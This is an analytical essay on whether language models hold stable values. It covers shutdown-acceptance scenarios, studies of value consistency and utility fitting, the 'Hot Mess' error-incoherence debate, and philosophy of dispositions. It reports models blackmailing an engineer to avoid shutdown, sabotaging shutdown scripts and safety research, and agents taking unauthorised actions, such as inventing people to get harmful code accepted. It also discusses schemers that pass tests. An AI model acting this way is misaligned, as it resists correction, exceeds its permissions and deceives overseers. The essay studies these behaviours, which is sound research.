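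A 10% probability of scheming could mean that one training run in ten produces a schemer, a split like the one in case C. It could also mean that every run produces the same kind of model, and we are 90% sure that it isn't a schemer. Retraining could reveal the first kind of variation, but it wouldn't resolve the second kind of uncertainty, because ten models that behaved alike could all be schemers.

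Neither meaning implies that a particular model is 10% a schemer. In case C, the developer might have the one model in ten that never accepts shutdown. If the proportions were reversed, the developer might have the one in ten that always accepts it. Knowing that training is likely or unlikely to produce a bad model therefore isn't enough to tell whether a particular model is bad.

One request is enough to tell the models in case C apart, but a schemer would try to pass any test. Suppose one run in ten produces a schemer, and a test exposes half of all schemers and never mistakes a harmless model for one. Passing the test then lowers the probability that a model is a schemer only from 10% to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). If the test never exposes a schemer, the probability stays at 10%, and the developer needs other evidence, perhaps from the model's activations.

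## Do a model's values hold from one prompt to another?

The second term of the variance formula measures how much one model's behaviour changes between contexts. It accounts for all the variance in case B, in which a model always accepts shutdown in 90% of contexts and never in the other 10%. Whether that model has a consistent value depends on what those 10% have in common.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

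Suppose a tester invents ten situations and words each of them in ten ways. One model refuses to shut down only when a burglar asks it to stop running a hospital's alarm system, and it refuses in all ten wordings of that situation. Another model refuses in every situation, but only in the one wording that lists "no" before "yes". Both accept shutdown in 90 of the 100 contexts, so both have a variance of 0.09. But applying the law of total variance again shows that all of the first model's variance is between situations, while all of the second model's is between wordings of the same situation.

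The first model may well have a stable value, such as obeying people with the authority to switch it off. The second model's refusals depend on something irrelevant to shutdown, so it's hard to see them as expressing any value.

If a model's answers reflect a value, they should stay the same when a question is rephrased or its options are reordered or relabelled, but they can properly change with the facts, such as who is asking. It is harder to say whether they should stay the same when the model is given a different role or different instructions. A barrister who argues for the defence one week and the prosecution the next hasn't changed her mind about crime. Similarly, a model that writes persuasive essays for both sides of a debate may be acting on a single value, such as doing what users ask.

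### Why studies of consistency disagree

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models were reasonably consistent. The researchers also tested people on paraphrases and related questions, and the models were at least as consistent as the human participants. Like people, the fine-tuned models were less consistent about some topics, such as euthanasia, than others, such as women's rights.

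A year later, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The models' preferred answers often changed when the researchers changed the style of the prompt, reversed the option labels or replaced the letters with numbers. Many tokenisers also treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and for some models, reading the answer from one instead of the other could change more than half of the answers.

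Part of this disagreement comes from model size. Moore and colleagues' favourable result is for large models, and they found that the order of the options biased smaller ones, such as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Shen and colleagues also found that larger models were steadier.

The two papers also measure consistency differently. We could count how often the most probable answer changes, or measure how far the probabilities move, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a new wording changes a model's probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49. The most probable answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the most probable answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.17.

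This matters for base models, which have had only pretraining. Using a version of the divergence, Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned models. Shen and colleagues found that most base models changed their preferred answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did, even though their probabilities moved less, because the options were nearly tied. A model that always gave every option the same probability would have a perfect divergence score without favouring any of them.

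Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that surveys do not reliably measure a model's cultural values. They tested whether results stay stable when the survey's design changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. A model could fail the second test and still have stable values if it always sided with Japanese respondents about family and with Swedish ones about religion, as a person could. The third test measures how well a model can play a role.

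Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) varied the instructions in *VAL-Bench*. They used a language model to turn controversies described on Wikipedia into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A second language model judged whether the two answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o scored 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. The judge gave an average of only 82 to pairs of answers that the researchers had designed to agree, so 68 is closer to the highest realistic score than it looks.

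Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, because they score a pair of prompts 100 if the model refuses both and 50 if it refuses one. But refusals contributed only about 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 68 points, and its pairs without a refusal averaged about 69. Claude was therefore fairly consistent when it answered, although in about a third of pairs at least one answer was that it didn't have enough information.

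GPT-4o almost never refused. Like the barrister, it may have treated both prompts as writing assignments, in which case its low score is weak evidence of unstable values. But the question in each prompt is why "you believe" something, and a barrister doesn't tell the court that she personally believes both sides. A model that complies with both prompts has therefore been insincere at least once.

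### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's choices were consistent enough for one utility function to describe them. They collected 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability of a model choosing one outcome over the other.

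They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The probability that the difference is positive is

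$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a value below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, then *z* is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should choose A 76% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best fit all the choices at once.

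The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, less than 1% of the triples sampled were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They found some of these values alarming. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences changed in future, although the researchers add that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes.

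But we can't infer from a figure of 76% what the model does in any particular context. One model might choose option A with probability 0.76 every time, as in case A. Another might always choose option A in 76% of contexts and always choose option B in the rest, as in case B. Both would produce the same pooled data and the same fitted means and variances.

A tester could distinguish the two models by asking the same question twice in exactly the same context. The first model would give the same answer both times in only 64% of cases (0.76² + 0.24²), while the second always would. If the answers depended on the context, the tester could change the order, the wording and the stated facts one at a time to find out which accounts for the 76/24 split.

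For example, a model that always picks the first option chooses A half the time once both orders are pooled. The formula therefore gives A and B the same utility, and the model looks indifferent between them, even though its choices carry no information about either. Critics of the paper pointed to questions on which the order of the options affected a model's choice more than the outcomes did. Its defenders answered that order is one of the influences the variances already include. That is correct, but it means that σ² combines influences that shouldn't affect a value with others that reasonably may. The objection is weaker for large models, which were more decisive in the pooled data. They couldn't have been if order had determined most of their choices.

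Pooling can also make coherent preferences look incoherent. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A > B > C when chatting, B > C > A when writing code and C > A > B when translating. Each ranking is coherent, but if we pool the three settings equally, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of mean utilities fits this cycle. But a low rate of cycles doesn't show that a model has the same ranking everywhere, because one common ranking could outweigh several rare ones.

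The exchange rates between lives need particular caution, because they turn a moderate preference, which might exist only in some contexts, into a large difference in the value of a life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them by fitting a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives from each country. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for two countries and *b* is 1.15 higher for the first. One life from the first country is then worth *e*^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, from the second. But if each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose one life from the first country over one from the second only 79% of the time.

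### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Finding a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices is fairly easy, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new options. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle, to happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. A model that prefers the ordinary ten minutes of happiness to some alternative should also prefer the more intense kinds to that alternative.

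*Incoherent Values?* had models compare each rung of 100 ladders, in which each rung is better than the one below, with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared the rungs with a fixed alternative, their chance of choosing the rung never fell as they moved up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The lab's summary of the paper shows that the model became less likely to choose happiness from the third rung to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

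One small dip is enough to fail this test, so a model with the random utilities that Mazeika and colleagues assume could fail by bad luck. Suppose it had a 50% chance of choosing one rung over the alternative and a 55% chance of choosing the next rung up. With 20 independent answers for each, the higher rung would get the lower score about 32% of the time. However, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report that most choices had probabilities near 0 or 1, so luck probably explains few of the failures.

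The test can also be too lenient. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the person would be, produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80%, and its average curves were notably flat.

The models did much better on looser measures. A curve that only rises or only falls explained about 93% of the variation in a typical set of seven choice rates. So the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues over coherence is largely about how many small reversals to tolerate. The two groups disagree more directly about scale. The table gives the percentage of cases without a dip, for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without "reasoning", a mode in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

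| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved coherence in every model here except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning was more coherent than either of the larger GPT models without it. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Coherence also depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for outcomes about personal freedom.

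### Strong and weak preferences

Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes the AI researcher Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences, which is useful for interpreting these results. Strong preferences "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear in averages over many trials but flip when the conditions change. Paleka treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

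Suppose a model always prefers A in 76% of contexts and B in the rest. If the contexts differ only in wording, its preference is weak. If a relevant fact accounts for the difference, the model may have a strong preference, such as "A, unless somebody gets hurt", that we have described too crudely. A fitted utility function can describe either kind of preference. Telling them apart depends on which variations count as "reasonable", and researchers have to decide that for themselves.

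Nottingham concludes that utility functions aren't a helpful way to think about language models, and proposes describing the probability of each action in each state instead. One argument is that the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways, but the formula above allows for random choices. The stronger argument is that preferences depend so much on context. But a separate list of probabilities for every state wouldn't predict how a model acts in a state nobody has tried, and such predictions are one of the main reasons to attribute values to a model.

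How well values predict new choices varies a lot between models. A researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as Tim used a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each of which brings two values into conflict, such as "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". An automated grader had scored how strongly each model's answers expressed the two values. Tim used a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the rating system in chess. It gives each value *i* a strength θ_i and estimates the probability that value *i* wins against value *j* as

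$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

GPT-4.1 mini's score for dramatic craft was 1.73 higher than its score for narrative restraint, so dramatic craft should win 85% of the time. For Grok 4, the difference was 7.10, so dramatic craft should win more than 99.9% of the time.

Tim fitted the strengths to 90% of the questions, then used them to predict the winners in the other 10%. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rankings also predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance for the four models tested, but this test used only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the models had strong preferences about them.

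The value rankings were much less useful for predicting refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, and the model generally refused just as often. This may be because safety training has given models something like fixed rules about refusals, which override their other preferences. If so, a ranking of ordinary values would be a poor guide to whether a model accepts shutdown.

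Survey answers predict even less. Shen and colleagues asked models, for example, how important family is, then had them rate a person's response to a spouse who suggests taking in elderly parents. For most models, the stated values correlated weakly with the ratings, between 0.2 and 0.4. For some smaller models, the correlation was absent or negative.

A model's preferences can change with the context even if the mechanism behind them is stable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single direction in a model's activations tracks which tasks the model prefers, even as prompts change those preferences.

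### Training a value in one setting and testing it in another

Developers can't train a model on every context it will meet, so they rely on its values carrying over from training to very different contexts. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, into fictional ethical dilemmas and found that they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think Claude 4 did this largely because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats. They think that training didn't carry over to the dilemmas, where the model was working as an agent with tools such as email.

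Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the researchers' tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this only lowered the rate to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

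They got the same improvement from a dataset about 28 times smaller that contained no such dilemmas, only examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical problem. The model trained this way also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training directly on the dilemmas hadn't improved results in separate audits. The same difference appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Its near-zero blackmail score was therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the same score would have been for a model trained on the advice examples.

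Some differences between contexts were hard to justify. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its beliefs when asked "what does Claude think" rather than "what do you think". These changes in wording shouldn't matter if the model is Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't fully identified with the character that the safety training describes, and so relied on what it had learned about fictional AIs in pretraining.

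They therefore trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

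The later training may explain some of this disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which would strengthen what the models had learned from the documents, while OpenAI's later training was for reasoning. The companies also used different documents and models, and neither has tried the other's documents on its own models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

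## If a model answers the same prompt differently each time, is that noise?

In case A, every model accepts shutdown nine times out of ten and refuses the tenth time, although its weights and context stay the same. We could dismiss the refusals as slips, which reveal no more about the model's values than a typing error does about the typist's. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI failures in general. They ask whether advanced systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions don't serve any goal, and try to find out by measuring how much models' mistakes vary.

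### Splitting error into bias and variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues average over one model's repeated answers (and, on multiple-choice tests, over different worked examples in the prompt), whereas the textbook version averages over retrained models.

We can write an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If *f* is the model's answer on one attempt, *f̄* is its average answer and *y* is the right answer, then

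$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert f-y\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\lVert \bar f-y\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues sum the variance and the error separately over all the questions, then divide.

Suppose a test has three options per question. Model X gives the same wrong answer every time on 30% of the questions and the right answer every time on the rest. Model Y picks the right answer 70% of the time on every question and each wrong one 15% of the time. If each answer is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others, a wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because two entries are off by 1. Both models therefore have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. All of Model X's error is bias, because its answers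 never vary. Model Y's average answer, with the right option listed first, is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), so its squared bias is 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.135.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 0.135 | 0.465 | 0.6 | 0.775 |

If we averaged ten answers to each question, Y's variance would fall to a tenth and its error to about 0.18, while X's error would still be 0.6.

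However, the score depends on what counts as one question. If we treat every context as a separate question about shutdown, a model in case A has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and a model in case B has 0, because the case B model is either always right or always wrong in any given context. If we treat all the contexts as versions of one question, both models score 0.9. Hägele and colleagues vary the worked examples, so the variance in their score reflects some of the prompt's influence as well as sampling.

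### What Hägele and colleagues found

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, sampling at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and GPQA, 500 programming problems, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. The main results use a logarithmic version of the decomposition, but squared error gave similar patterns.

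Their most robust result is that, on every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half.

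*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests instead that a short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can support almost any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. That would be a good reason not to conclude that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal, though people who give models long tasks would still get varied mistakes.

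The results on size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easier MMLU questions but rose on the hardest ones. It also rose with size on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

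However, two methods reduced error-incoherence. Allowing models to reason for longer, through a setting that developers provide, reduced it slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

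Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### A larger share of fewer mistakes

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a researcher who posts as RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" even though it would hardly ever fail, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

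Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is meant to describe what a model's errors are like, regardless of how many it makes. He would also prefer the model with the tiny bias, because if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it for, that goal would differ between copies and over time. He apologised for sloppy wording in the blog post about the paper and revised it. In the discussion of RobertM's post, the authors also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished this from whether the mistakes within a single transcript are related. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", although Hägele and colleagues' ICLR abstract still uses "incoherence".

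*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) makes the most damaging criticism. It shows that in the logarithmic version, nearly all the error on a question counts as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right, so Model Y would score about 1 instead of 0.775. Over a whole test, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

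So a model can become more consistent and still get a worse score. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100 and gets each of the other 60 right 80% of the time. On average it makes 52 mistakes, of which 12 are departures from its usual answer, and it scores 12/52, or 0.23. A large model always gets 10 questions wrong and gets the other 90 right 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer only 9 times, but it makes only 19 mistakes, so it scores 0.47. (Squared error gives similar scores, 0.18 and 0.43 if there are two options, so this problem isn't limited to the logarithmic version.)

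Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, even on the hardest fifth of MMLU. This is compatible with the original finding, because larger models change their answers less often but those changes make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes. It would be misleading to call the larger models more of a "hot mess" when their answers vary less.

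### Plans that appear in only some runs

Even a fair measure of variance between runs wouldn't show that a model has no goals. Suppose a model carries out a harmful plan with great skill in 15% of runs and behaves well in the rest. If we score each run as harmful or harmless, the error is 0.3 and the variance is 0.255, so the error-incoherence is 0.85. In general, if the proportion of harmful runs is *p*, the score is

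$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2p}=1-p$$

The score therefore depends only on how often the harm occurs. A harm that occurs in 1% of runs scores 0.99, whether it is a brilliant plot or a random blunder.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as reporting that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, one agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards.

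An agent that invents people to vouch for its own code is taking several steps towards one end, so its run was coherent even though most runs contained no such behaviour. The agent may only have been trying to solve the exercise, so this isn't good evidence that it had a goal of its own, but the behaviour wasn't an accident either. eWeek also reports that in Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. By the formula above, the safer model would have an error-incoherence of 0.7 and the more dangerous one 0.2.

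RobertM also objects that the paper assumes models don't scheme. Sohl-Dickstein answers that scheming would show up as bias, because a schemer would consistently cause an unwanted outcome. That is true if the model schemes while it is being measured. But a schemer that behaves well in tests would make only unintended mistakes there, and those could easily be mostly variance.

Bias is also defined only relative to a target. Hägele and colleagues used right answers or software tests as targets, so most of their tasks measure correctness. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong in a different way each time may still have steady values. Their questions about survival and disconnection are closer to values, but when they removed the multiple-choice options, they could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning and had no measure of bias to compare that with.

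The models were also from 2025, but newer ones still vary a lot from run to run, at least in skill. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks five times. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model, at ±0.4 points, but only because larger variations on individual tasks cancelled out. Its scores on a single task had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was only 7.3 points, so a strong model need not be this inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 36% of tasks in all ten attempts and about another 42% in only some of them.

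Comparing only the results of runs can hide how the agent reached them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure separately whether an agent's runs have the same result and whether they involve similar actions. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares how closely agents kept to a standard route through each task. When an agent failed all three attempts at a task, its runs varied less on this measure than when it had mixed results (a standard deviation of 0.099 against 0.109). The paper interprets this to mean that agents that fail every time reliably take a wrong route, while agents with mixed results drift off the right one by chance. The difference is small, and neither paper measures whether the steps within one run serve a common purpose, which we would need to know to attribute a goal to that run.

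### Three readings of a 70/30 split

Suppose a model gets the same prompt many times and chooses A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. The prompt may be ambiguous. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of problems. Later researchers found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over the task. The models had probably interpreted the original instruction differently from run to run. Answers may also vary because the model is indifferent but has to pick an option. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to questions about whose lives to save, GPT-4o chose it every time.

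To rule out both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only about 1.06 positions per question, so much of the variation in other studies may come from the questions. (Twenty samples would miss a position that the model takes 5% of the time in about 36% of cases.)

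If a split remains on a clear question that matters, it has at least three possible explanations.

The model may have a fixed preference for A and sometimes choose B because of noise. The random-utility formula in the previous section is based on this assumption, which best fits the idea that choosing B is a slip.

The model might also have a mixture of goals, pursuing one throughout 70% of runs and a different one throughout the rest. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code comes close to this. When Graham and colleagues asked it who it was 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. But single answers can make a mixture look more orderly than it is. Another fine-tuned version often answered as though it were Adolf Hitler, but it was equally likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", which looks more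 like a loose association than a character with goals.

The third explanation is a settled policy of randomising. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two buildings each night, with contents worth 7 and 3. If the guard always watches the first, a thief who knows this robs the second and takes 3 every night. If the guard instead watches the first with probability 0.7, the thief can expect 2.1 from either building (0.3 × 7 or 0.7 × 3), and the guard can't do any better than this. Someone who scored "watch the first building" as the right answer would give this guard an error-incoherence of 0.7. A commenter on RobertM's post made the same point about games, where perfect play often requires unpredictability.

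### Telling the readings apart

Lowering the temperature isn't a very informative test of whether the variation is noise. If the choice comes down to one token, halving the temperature squares the odds and turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16, whatever the reason for the split. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the more likely option. Giving the model a random number generator at temperature 0 would be more useful, because a model with a policy of randomising would have a reason to use it.

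Changing the stakes should also help distinguish a good randomiser from a model with a noisy preference. If the contents of both buildings become ten times as valuable, the randomiser still watches the first building 70% of the time. The model with a noisy preference should choose the first building almost every time, as long as the noise stays the same size. If the values become 6 and 4, the randomiser should move to exactly 60/40.

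A mixture of goals should show up in longer runs. Suppose a run involves ten decisions, each of which can serve A or B. If independent noise affects each decision, only about six runs in a million will serve B all ten times, and a typical run will contain about three decisions for B. With a mixture of goals, 30% of runs will serve B throughout. (A guard who randomises every night looks like the noisy model here, so this test can't replace the one with the stakes.)

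But the decisions in a run may also agree because each one becomes part of the context for the next. A model that chooses B once by chance may keep choosing B because that choice is already in the transcript. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started to sabotage safety research on its own, but that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Researchers could test for this effect by replacing the first decision in a transcript with its opposite. If the model then follows the new direction just as competently, the transcript is keeping its decisions consistent.

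Another commenter on RobertM's post doubted that an agent picking its goals at random could be dangerous, because it would forget yesterday's goal, pick a new one and act ineffectively. But within a run, the goal stays in the transcript. The argument works better against a plot that needs many separate runs to cooperate, unless the agent can leave notes for itself.

Before the first token of the answer, the same weights process the same context, so the network's internal activations are the same in every run apart from rounding. At that point, the model can't have one goal in some runs and another in the rest. If it later pursues different goals in different runs, the difference has to begin with the sampled tokens. In case C, by contrast, training has already determined which kind of model the developer has.

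Researchers could therefore compare activations a few steps into many runs. If the activations formed two groups that stayed separate for the rest of the run, that would suggest a mixture of goals, while a single cluster would fit noise better. If the activations just before the choice represented a reason to be unpredictable, that would suggest a policy of randomising. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) makes a related but more limited comparison, between agents' activations at the fourth step and how much their behaviour varied between runs of the same question. Across 44 hard questions, behaviour varied more when the average activations were closer to the typical pattern for hard questions (a correlation of 0.43). This could help predict which questions will produce varied runs, but not whether an agent is pursuing different goals in two of those runs.

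## Can one object have a disposition that shows only some of the time?

A wine glass is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard. Fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave in given circumstances. Many philosophers think wanting something is a disposition too. If they are right, a model that accepts shutdown in only some contexts or samples might still have a value of its own, just as a glass can survive a few falls and still be fragile.

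### When a test doesn't reveal a disposition

On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. More generally, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis and explains why it is false.

The philosopher C. B. Martin published the original counterexample in 1994. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a live wire is one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead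 whenever a conductor touches it. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker is enough to do this. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if testing it would make it disappear.

Lewis's example is a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it unbreakable. Lewis concludes that the glass is still fragile despite this protection, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. He attributes the protection to a disposition of the sorcerer.

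Lewis therefore repairs the analysis. Slightly simplified, his condition for fragility is that the glass has some internal property *B*, such as a weak molecular structure, and that if somebody struck the glass and it kept *B* for long enough, the blow and *B* would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition because it would break if it kept its structure. The dead wire fails the matching condition for conducting because it doesn't yet have the property that would make it conduct. Lewis requires the glass to keep only *B*, rather than stay exactly as it is inside, because a glass that didn't bend, compress or vibrate when struck would never break, and so no glass would count as fragile.

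Packing material raises a different problem. If somebody struck a well-packed glass, the packing would stop it from breaking but leave its structure unchanged, so the packing "masks" the fragility without removing it. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees with other critics that Lewis's repair solves the problem of finks but not that of masks. Lewis prefers to include the exception in the stimulus, so that a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote, and a glass is disposed to break if somebody strikes it while it is unpacked.

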